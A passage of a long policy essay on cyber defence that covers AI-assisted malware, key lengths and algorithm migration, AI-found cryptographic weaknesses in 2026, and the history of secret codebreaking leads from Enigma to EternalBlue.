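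Jin and colleagues also consider cases where people have to review what an AI system flags. If there are too few reviewers, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a company's monitoring system checks a million events a day, ten of which belong to real attacks, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. Its staff would have to find the ten among about 1,000 false alarms. A model that flagged more events could leave them worse off.

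### AI-assisted malware in 2025 and 2026

Kaspersky's count of new malware files was only 7% higher in 2025 than in 2024. It might have risen more if AI had made new malware almost effortless to produce. But this is weak evidence that AI changed little, because attackers could already produce slightly different copies easily and automatically. The count also doesn't identify which files an AI model helped to write.

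Reports of individual cases are more informative about the effect. In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller who apparently couldn't have built ransomware without help, but used Claude to make some and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. That November, Google's threat researchers reported the first malware they had found that queries a language model while it runs. Some of it was still experimental, but Russian state hackers had used one example against Ukraine.

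These cases show more people gaining an existing ability and early attempts at something new, but they don't show that antivirus had stopped working. In November 2026, Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which also relied on weaknesses defenders already knew about.

The trend could still turn against defenders. The National Academies warn that AI agents could change an attacker's tactics at machine speed. In the example above, that would lower the attacker's $k$. AI also helps defenders analyse samples, so $T$ may fall too. Public counts of malware can't show which is falling faster.

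### A follower that could afford some losses

Antivirus companies had better tools than most attackers, but they were usually behind on new malware. An attacker wrote a program, and the companies learned to recognise it hours or days later. Sample sharing, cloud analysis and automation shortened that lag. Heuristics and machine learning sometimes caught a program the first time it appeared, but never reliably enough for customers to do without the other methods.

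Antivirus customers were paying to keep losses tolerable. The payment industry manages fraud in much the same way. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but fallen slightly as a share of all payments, which Clayton counted as winning. This standard is reasonable when a bank can refund the customer or a user can restore files from a backup.

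This kind of defence works much less well against rare but disastrous attacks. A defence that stopped 99.9% of the malicious files Kaspersky counts would still miss 500 a day. A country could live with that for decades, as countries have, if each one only took up somebody's afternoon. But if even one could shut down a power grid for a month, stopping 99.9% would not be enough, and the defender would need protection that still worked after the malware got through.

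## Cryptography: a cheap lead that can end suddenly

Encryption is the best case for a lasting defensive lead. An ordinary phone can protect a message against every computer in the world, and a slightly longer key makes up for years of progress in computing. A well-designed cipher can go decades without a change, whereas antivirus companies must analyse new files every day. But encryption is safe only while certain mathematical problems stay hard, and nobody can guarantee that they will. In December 2026 two AI companies confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

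### The cost of one more bit

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and in a symmetric cipher the sender and the receiver use the same key. If the cipher is ideal, an attacker without the key can do no better than try every possible one, which is a brute-force attack. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. On average the attacker finds the right one about halfway through, so the number of attempts is

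$$W(n) = 2^{n-1}$$

Each extra bit doubles this number. The table assumes an attacker who can test a billion billion keys a second.

| Key length | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.04 seconds |
| 80 bits | 7 days |
| 112 bits | 82 million years |
| 128 bits | 5.4 trillion years |
| 256 bits | about 2 × 10⁵¹ years |

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, processes each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Encrypting with the longer key therefore takes about 40% more work, but a brute-force attack takes $2^{128}$ times as long.

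Longer keys can offset even very fast growth in an attacker's computing power. If that power grew 12-fold a year, the rate assumed above for AI developers' effective compute, adding about 3.6 bits to the key each year would cancel the growth. A single move from 128 to 256 bits would cover about 36 years. A leader in AI, by contrast, has to match its rival's growth every year.

A phone is far weaker than a government's data centre, but using a key is so much easier than guessing it that the phone's owner is still safe.

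### Why RSA keys have to grow faster

Two strangers who want to use a symmetric cipher first have to agree on a key. Public-key cryptography lets them do this over an open connection, and lets software companies sign their updates so that users can check where the updates came from. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every possibility, so each extra bit in an RSA key adds less protection than an extra bit in a symmetric key.

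Cryptographers compare systems by security strength. A system has 128 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about as much work as trying $2^{128}$ keys. The first three RSA sizes below come from *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's civilian cryptography standards. The last comes from NIST's guidance on managing keys.

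| Security strength | Ideal symmetric key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 80 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 112 bits | 112 bits | 2,048 bits |
| 128 bits | 128 bits | 3,072 bits |
| 256 bits | 256 bits | 15,360 bits |

The work needed to use an RSA private key grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. Going from 128 to 256 bits of strength requires a key about five times as long, so each use would take about 125 times as much work, compared with 40% more for AES. The change would still favour the defender, since the attacker's work would rise by a factor of $2^{128}$, but on a small device the user would notice the delay.

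RSA users have also had to switch to longer keys. NIST required keys of at least 1,024 bits when it first approved RSA for digital signatures in 2000, and raised the minimum to 2,048 in 2013 because computers and factoring methods had improved. Barker and colleagues point out that many devices can use only one RSA key size, so their owners have to replace the device to get a longer key.

A large quantum computer would end the defender's lead in RSA. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for such a machine to factor large numbers so efficiently that longer keys would offer little help. The same method works against elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key system. The known quantum attack on symmetric ciphers is much weaker. It at most halves a key's effective length, so a 256-bit key would keep at least 128 bits of strength. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer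 big enough for either attack.

### Longer keys don't protect against better mathematics

Nobody has proved that breaking AES or factoring large numbers is hard. A proof for factoring would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. One cipher, the one-time pad, has a proof of perfect secrecy, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages it will ever protect. Confidence in everything else comes from years of failed attempts to break it.

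That confidence can disappear quickly. In 2022 NIST was still considering SIKE, a public-key system designed to resist quantum computers, which cryptographers had studied for about a decade. Two researchers in Belgium then found a method that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Longer keys would not have made it secure at any practical size.

Other discoveries remove only part of the security margin. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next signature standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work to break the middle-sized version from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ operations. That is still far too many to be practical, but computers that doubled in speed every two years would take 84 years to make up the 42 bits of difference. The model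 developed and checked the result in about 60 hours.

Doubling HAWK's key size would have restored its lost strength, but Anthropic notes that this would have removed much of the reason for choosing it. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, which was easy because it was only a candidate. Replacing an algorithm takes much longer when millions of systems already use it.

### How long it takes to retire an algorithm

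The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used a 56-bit key, in 1977. Government codebreakers knew things about its design that outsiders took years to discover, but the short key length was public from the start. Also in 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1997 volunteers found one in about three months using thousands of ordinary computers. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

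In 1999, NIST introduced a stopgap called Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three keys. AES followed in 2001, and NIST withdrew DES in 2005 but allowed Triple DES until the end of 2023. By Barker and colleagues' count, the move from Triple DES to AES took 23 years.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint, not the file. If an attacker can produce a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

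The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in MD5 in 1996, and a Chinese team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced full collisions in 2004. Many systems kept using MD5. In 2012, investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature. In 2024, researchers showed that RADIUS, a protocol many networks use to check logins, still relied on MD5 in a way attackers could exploit.

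SHA-1 followed a similar course. In 2005 researchers showed that finding a SHA-1 collision took less work than the algorithm's designers had intended, and the next year NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Google and a Dutch research institute produced the first public collision in 2017. NIST now recommends that everyone stop using it by the end of 2030.

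| Algorithm | First public warning | Working attack shown | Retirement | From warning to attack | From attack to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997 | 2005 | 20 years | 8 years |
| MD5 | 1996 | 2004 | Still in some use in 2024 | 8 years | At least 20 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2030 (planned) | 12 years | 13 years |

Each algorithm stayed in use for years after someone publicly demonstrated a working attack. The warnings came 8 to 20 years ahead, early enough for users to have switched in time. Barker and colleagues write that algorithms rarely fail without warning. That was true while human mathematicians improved the attacks, but may be less true when a model can remove 42 bits in 60 hours.

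Most of the delay arises because both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm. A website operator who switches off the old one may lock out visitors with old devices, and usually can't tell how many there are. Certificates used to verify other certificates often have to last for decades, and dropping the algorithm behind one invalidates everything that depends on it. Equipment in remote places or in space is even harder to update. Barker and colleagues say social pressure is often necessary. For example, web browsers kept supporting the weak cipher RC4 until one engineer, Andrei Popov, led an effort to remove it.

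### Cryptographic agility

Barker and colleagues define cryptographic agility as the capabilities an organisation needs to replace and adapt the algorithms in its software, hardware and communication protocols "while preserving security and ongoing operations". NIST published their paper in December 2025, when the main reason for switching algorithms was still the threat of quantum computers.

To be agile, a communication protocol first needs a label for each cryptographic algorithm. Two computers use the labels to tell each other which algorithms they support, then choose one they share. Without labels, the protocol needs a new version whenever an algorithm changes. Standards bodies can also list the required algorithms in a separate document, so that they can revise the list without reopening the rest of the standard. Ideally, they add a replacement long before they need it. For example,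 the secure email standard S/MIME introduced AES in 2004 and made it compulsory in 2010.

Programs on a computer can leave encryption to a shared library, so an administrator can change the algorithm for all of them at once by updating the library or its settings. The settings can also treat old and new data differently, for example by stopping programs from encrypting new data with Triple DES but still letting them decrypt old files.

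Hardware is much less flexible, because most chips can't be given a new algorithm after they leave the factory. Barker and colleagues recommend that designers of such devices start with the most conservative algorithms, strong enough to last the device's whole life. For old systems that nobody can safely modify, an organisation can install a gateway that adds modern encryption from outside.

The paper also recommends that an organisation make an inventory of every use of cryptography, list the most important systems to fix first, and make an official responsible for the work. The organisation should then repeat the process as threats change. The paper describes four levels of maturity, from groups that each choose their own cryptography without a plan to companies whose developers consider agility in every line of code.

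All this has drawbacks, some of them in security. Attackers who can interfere while two computers are choosing an algorithm may trick them into picking a weak one. Each additional option also means more code to test and more places for flaws, so Barker and colleagues advise removing old algorithms as soon as possible.

Space and speed are the biggest constraints. An RSA signature with 128 bits of strength takes up 384 bytes, compared with 2,420 bytes for one made with ML-DSA, a new standard designed to resist quantum computers. Small devices may have no room for several algorithms, and longer signatures slow down every connection that uses them.

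A hybrid combines an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. This protects users if the new algorithm has a flaw. But it makes the protocol more complicated, and users may have to migrate a second time when the old algorithm has to be removed. For signatures, organisations may also have to set up a new chain of trusted certificates twice.

### When to start replacing

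The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years the migration will take and $z$ the number of years until an attacker can break the current algorithm. There is a problem if

$$x + y > z$$

The rule covers attackers who record encrypted traffic now and wait until they can read it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this.

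Suppose a company's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration to new encryption will take 7, and attackers will be able to break its current encryption in 12. Records it sends at the end of year 7 need protection until year 17, but attackers could read them from year 12. To protect all its records, the company must finish migrating within two years. If a mathematical discovery then lets attackers break the encryption in 8 years instead of 12, even a migration that finished today would be too late for some of the traffic they have already recorded.

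For most signatures $x$ is close to zero, because a forged signature on an old login does little harm. Devices that use a built-in key to check their own software are an exception, because they need trustworthy signatures for as long as they run.

The White House estimated in July 2024 that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is less than Anthropic's estimated computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, and the project has an end date. The estimate excludes national security systems and the private sector, and is based on a slower schedule than the government now wants.

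### The discoveries of autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for those variables satisfies a list of simple conditions.

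Anyone can translate breaking a cipher into a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough method would break ciphers too. But P versus NP is still open, and the refutation concerns what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Translating a cipher also creates many extra variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cipher with a 128-bit key becomes a problem with 10,000 variables, and that a new, faster-than-exponential method takes $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps. It would still need about $2^{750}$ steps, far more than the $2^{128}$ needed to try every key. RSA has also stayed in use for decades, and its users responded to faster-than-exponential factoring methods with longer keys.

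In November, rumours spread that AI had secretly broken RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-DSA uses it, and so does ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing on keys. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

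Anthropic had shown the work in advance to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers. The panel found that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the standards' lowest security level. The attacks cryptographers already knew need far fewer operations, and even those are impractical. The papers contained no new way to attack lattice cryptography with ordinary computers, and no new quantum attack on versions built on lattices with less structure.

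The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they can ever make it practical. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The structure saves space. Users who distrust it can choose FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, but its smallest public keys are 9,616 bytes, about 12 times as long as the 800-byte keys of the smallest ML-KEM.

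The panel advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level their systems support, and combine algorithms that rely on different mathematics. According to Martin, the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large network company, usually alongside an older algorithm.

Two days later the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office made a different announcement, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They did not name the algorithms.

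On the same day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists its instructions, which include making an inventory of public-key algorithms and dealing with equipment that can't be updated. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment has cryptography built in for its whole working life, so buying the wrong equipment now could mean an expensive replacement later.

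NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published results. It urged organisations to accelerate their migration "aggressively", starting with their most critical systems. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

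In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods they affect. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public.

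Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only reduce their security margin. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the dates of discovery. This makes it harder for attackers to reproduce the work, but it also left the public unsure how serious the findings are. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week while shares in security companies rose sharply.

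### Who will migrate in time

The two AI companies had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. Most other deadlines are later.

| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
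| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The federal dates come from an executive order of June 2026. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out a similar timetable for NIST's rules in October, before the discoveries became public. NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). After 2035, it will forbid public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

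Under Mosca's rule, the later an organisation replaces its old encryption, the longer that encryption has to remain unbroken. If information must stay secret for 10 years, an agency that sends it under the old encryption at the end of 2035 is relying on nobody being able to break that encryption before the end of 2045. A company that finishes switching in mid-2027 needs the old encryption to last only until mid-2037.

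Other developers may not be far behind. Open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months in 2026. Nobody has measured the lag for finding mathematical weaknesses, and these discoveries came from unreleased models. But if the lag were similar, other developers could find the same weaknesses during 2027, before most organisations had replaced the affected algorithms. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither can count on being the only one to know.

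The government may try to lengthen the lead by slowing the research. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks restrictions are unwise and won't work. The companies also oppose them, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have a business interest in that conclusion, but it fits the evidence of independent discovery. A shutdown might delay rivals who learn from American labs, but it would also stop those labs from testing the new standards while organisations are still deciding how far to rely on them.

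### Planning for an algorithm to fail

Cryptographic agility is preparation for losing a lead. A defender can't choose when someone will find a better attack, but can choose how long the replacement will take. Suppose an algorithm has the same chance $p$ of failing each year, without warning, and replacing it takes $y$ years. On average it lasts $1/p$ years before it fails, so the share of time its users spend with a broken algorithm is

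$$\frac{y}{y + 1/p}$$

| Chance of failure each year | Replacement takes 10 years | Replacement takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 9% |

If AI raised the yearly chance of an algorithm failing from 2% to 10%, an organisation that needs 10 years to replace it would be exposed half the time. One that needs a year would be exposed 9% of the time, about as much as the slower organisation would be if failures came once a century. Real failures have usually come with some warning, which Toner would call an adaptation buffer, so these figures are too pessimistic for any organisation that acts on the warning.

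The cost of agility depends mainly on how many systems an organisation has and how often it needs to change them. Unlike the cost of a fixed lead in AI, it doesn't have to rise whenever an attacker buys more computers. An organisation can also do much of the work while the current algorithm is still safe, for instance by choosing equipment it can update.

Defenders also need another algorithm to switch to. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for the lattice-based ML-KEM, although ML-KEM had no known practical weakness. A backup is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original, so cryptographers have to keep studying several kinds of mathematics, including some that most users may never need.

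Even a perfect replacement algorithm protects only what people encrypt after they install it. If an attacker has already recorded a message encrypted with the old algorithm, the sender can no longer protect it.

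## Signals intelligence: long secret leads and how they ended

Signals intelligence agencies intercept other countries' communications and try to read them. Several have held secret leads over their opponents for years. They mostly used these leads to break codes, so the leader was usually the attacker. But a codebreaker, like a defender who relies on having the best AI, faces opponents who can improve their methods at any time.

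| Secret lead | How long it lasted | Main known cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Germany's Enigma messages | 1932–1945, with gaps | Hundreds of machines and about 10,000 staff at the main British site | Germany's defeat |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970–1976 | A few mathematicians' time | Outsiders discovered it |
| An unpublished attack on ciphers | 1974–1990 | Years of suspicion about DES | Outsiders discovered it |
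| Rigged encryption machines | 1970–2018 | $5.75 million, then $17 million | Customers moved to other encryption |
| A flaw in Windows | About five years | Worldwide damage after the leak | Someone leaked it |

### Reading Enigma

In the Second World War the German armed forces encrypted radio messages with a machine called Enigma, which scrambled letters with a set of wired wheels, or rotors. Operators changed its settings every day. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the NSA, describes how Polish mathematicians worked out the rotors' wiring in the early 1930s. By 1938 their machines could find the settings in two hours or less. Then the Germans added two rotors to each Enigma's set, so that operators chose three from five. The Polish machine contained the equivalent of six Enigmas, and it would now have needed sixty, ten times as many.

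Poland shared its work with Britain and France in July 1939. The mathematicians Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman then designed a faster machine, the bombe, for Britain's codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. A British company built about 210 of them during the war, each weighing a ton.

The German navy used Enigma more carefully than the army and air force did, and Britain could read few of its messages until May 1941. That month British sailors captured the submarine U-110 with its codebooks and Enigma settings. They worked hard to convince the surviving crew that the submarine had sunk before anyone could board it.

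In February 1942 Germany's Atlantic submarines switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor and adopted a new code. Bletchley had known the change was coming and had worked out the new rotor's wiring from a German mistake. But its bombes could handle only three rotors, and it lost access to the submarines' messages for about ten months. Two British sailors died retrieving documents from another submarine, U-559, and those documents helped Bletchley start reading the messages again on 13 December. Even then it usually read them a day and a half late, and occasionally ten days late.

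The US Navy grew tired of waiting for a British four-rotor bombe and approved its own programme in September 1942. About 200 sailors and 600 women from the naval reserve eventually joined the civilian staff at a cash register factory in Dayton, Ohio, to build the machines. By the end of June 1943, such machines were the only way to read the submarines' messages. Britain had its own four-rotor bombes by then, but building them took resources away from the machines it needed for German army and air force traffic.

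German submarines sank 216 ships off the American East Coast between January and March 1942, but the Allies' loss of access to Enigma explains only part of this. The sinkings began before the Germans introduced the fourth rotor, American ships were sailing without convoys, and lights on shore made them easy to see at night. The Allies also won the decisive month of the Atlantic campaign, May 1943, while the American machines were still under construction. The episode is better evidence of the cost of recovering a lead than of how many ships the lead saved.

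### Two discoveries that outsiders made again

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, wrote an internal paper on what would become public-key cryptography. Two colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, made the idea practical. A book in O'Reilly's online library dates Cocks's report, which described a variant of RSA, to 1973, and Williamson's first report to 1974. Williamson had found the key-agreement method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. RSA's inventors described their system in 1977. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and two to four years ahead on working methods.

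GCHQ seems to have gained little from discovering public-key encryption first. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that its researchers didn't see their idea as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and that digital signatures didn't occur to them. Businesses and private users had needs that people securing a military never thought of. Schneier's argument may be a little unfair, since Ellis claimed in a 1987 review that he had the same motivation as Diffie and Hellman. But as far as anyone outside knows, GCHQ never used the method before it was discovered publicly.

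GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret for another two decades. It made no official disclosure until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's profile of Diffie, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. By then the public version was protecting online purchases and software updates in Britain and elsewhere, and it did far more for the security of British communications than the secret one.

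The IBM team that designed DES kept a similar secret. By 1974 it knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers by comparing how they treat pairs of related messages. Coppersmith, a member of the team, later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they built DES to resist the method. After discussions with the NSA, they didn't publish their reasons for the design, because doing so would have revealed the method and weakened an American advantage over other countries.

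The secret lasted about 16 years. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the method in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990 after using it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. NTT's designers had been working without knowing the method, which IBM's team had known for more than a decade.

DES held up well against the attack. Even the best published version required getting the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. But because the designers wouldn't explain their choices, many people suspected them of hiding a weakness. The NSA's role added to the suspicion. An article in the digital library SolarSPELL quotes an account in which the agency helped strengthen DES against everything except brute force, while trying to cut its key from 64 bits to 48. The agency and the designers compromised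 on 56 bits, and DES was later retired because that key was too short.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Much of what outsiders know about its history comes from a Washington Post investigation, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best models only to governments the United States approved of, in return for up to $700,000. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million.

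The new owners sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. NSA cryptographers helped design the weaknesses, which sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines. American spies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications.

This lead cost very little because the agencies weakened their opponents' encryption instead of trying to stay ahead of it. The customers paid for the machines, and for years the two agencies split the profits.

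Hiding the weaknesses from the company's own staff was difficult. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in the machines Syria was using, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The next year the NSA objected to a new recruit, Mengia Caflisch, as "too bright to remain unwitting". Caflisch went on to design a cipher so strong that the agency feared it would be unbreakable. The company made 50 machines with it before managers noticed, then sold them to banks to keep them away from governments.

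In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto's salesmen, who knew nothing about the weaknesses, and held him for nine months. The publicity led at least six countries to cancel or suspend their contracts, though Iran resumed buying the machines almost at once. Germany left the partnership in 1993 and sold its share to the CIA for $17 million.

The lead faded slowly after that. Strong encryption spread to ordinary computers and phones, and by the mid-1990s the company needed American government money to survive. Intelligence kept coming in, partly because many governments never replaced their old machines. According to current and former officials, the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

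### "Nobody but us"

The United States could attack Enigma and protect its own cipher machine, SIGABA, without conflict, because each side used its own equipment. Today governments, criminals and ordinary citizens use the same operating systems, phones and ciphers, so an agency that leaves a flaw open to spy on an enemy also leaves its own country exposed.

Buchanan's 2017 essay *Nobody But Us* describes how the NSA tried to close the weaknesses that other countries could exploit and kept for itself those that only the United States could. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that needed "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement" to exploit. He thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to fix such a weakness.

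Some American advantages came from money and mathematical skill, others from geography and law. According to a leaked NSA estimate, about 90% of the world's internet traffic once crossed the United States. American companies also stored much of the world's email, and the government could legally demand it. In 2012 the president's daily intelligence briefing reportedly cited information from one programme that collected such data 1,477 times. The spending formula for AI doesn't describe these leads well, because a rival couldn't match them just by buying more computers.

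Buchanan argues that three changes were ending this period. The first was that other countries' hackers had improved. In 2008 someone altered security equipment made by the American company Juniper so that anyone who knew a secret could read the traffic it protected. Many experts assume that the NSA was responsible, though Juniper denies acting at its direction. In 2012 somebody else, quite possibly a foreign intelligence service, altered the equipment again so that it could read the traffic with a secret of its own. Juniper's customers included the US government and NATO.

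Encryption has also become standard in messaging apps. An agency that taps a cable now often collects messages it can't read. The companies that run the apps can't read them either, so a legal demand to those companies produces much less.

Finally, methods had become harder to keep secret. The FBI began using hacking tools in criminal cases, where defendants can ask how the tools work, and it dropped some prosecutions to avoid answering. A lead of this kind can also end without anyone catching up, because an adversary who merely learns which ciphers the NSA can break can avoid them, as internal NSA documents warn.

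### The leak of 2017

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that used a flaw in Windows to spread quickly from one computer to others on the same network. According to Buchanan, the agency reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. One NSA employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite".

In August 2016 an unknown group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Someone, probably the NSA, warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published one of the tools, EternalBlue, in April. On 12 May attackers used it in the WannaCry worm, which hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

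Britain's health service was among the victims. The National Audit Office, which checks British public spending, found that the attack affected at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. The health service estimated that it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a researcher hadn't found a way to switch the worm off that evening.

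Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the cost of WannaCry and NotPetya, both of which used the leaked tools, at billions of dollars each. Clayton's estimate for the two together is much lower.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, found that 15 months after the first release, the NSA was still replacing many of its hacking tools and had cut back its operations. It was giving staff lie detector tests, and experienced hackers were leaving for better-paid jobs. Investigators still didn't know whether an outsider had broken in or an employee had taken the tools. Schneier (2018), in *NSA Morale*, expected the recovery to take most of a decade.

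The NSA was only partly responsible for what happened to the hospitals. A patch had been available for about two months, and the National Audit Office concluded that basic precautions would have prevented the infections. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it started using it, hospitals would have had about five years to install a patch. The agency says it tells companies about more than 90% of the flaws it finds. It kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret because it was so useful, which also made it unusually dangerous once others could exploit it.

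### What the budgets cover

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists the American intelligence agencies' secret budget request for that year. It came to $52.6 billion and gave priority to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Buchanan puts the NSA's annual budget at more than $10 billion, including more than $250 million for BULLRUN, its programme against encryption.

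The larger figure covers interception, hacking and analysis as well as codebreaking, and it leaves out a separate budget for military intelligence. The smaller figure comes from a budget document about influencing the design of commercial products, so it probably doesn't include the NSA's biggest computers. Telecommunications companies also received hundreds of millions of dollars a year from the wider intelligence budget for their help. These figures are too broad to separate the cost of staying ahead from the cost of the agency's daily work.

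Researchers estimated that a computer costing several hundred million dollars could break one a year of the widely used settings for exchanging encryption keys. Breaking the most common setting would expose about two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that many companies use. The NSA could easily afford such a machine, but there is no public proof that it built one. A network's owner could avoid the attack at very little cost by switching to a stronger setting.

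Buying Crypto AG in 1970 cost about $35 million in 2013 money, or roughly seven weeks of spending on the $250 million-a-year programme.

### Costs that a spending ratio misses

A leader who wants to keep a capability secret can't use it freely. Britain didn't act on Enigma messages alone without first giving the Germans another explanation for how it knew. Usually it sent an aircraft over the target so the enemy would think the crew had spotted it. Each flight took time and put a crew at risk to protect information Britain already had.

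President Reagan was less careful in 1986, when he justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. The strikes followed a bombing in West Berlin that killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines and began to worry about its own. In 1992 it arrested the company's salesman.

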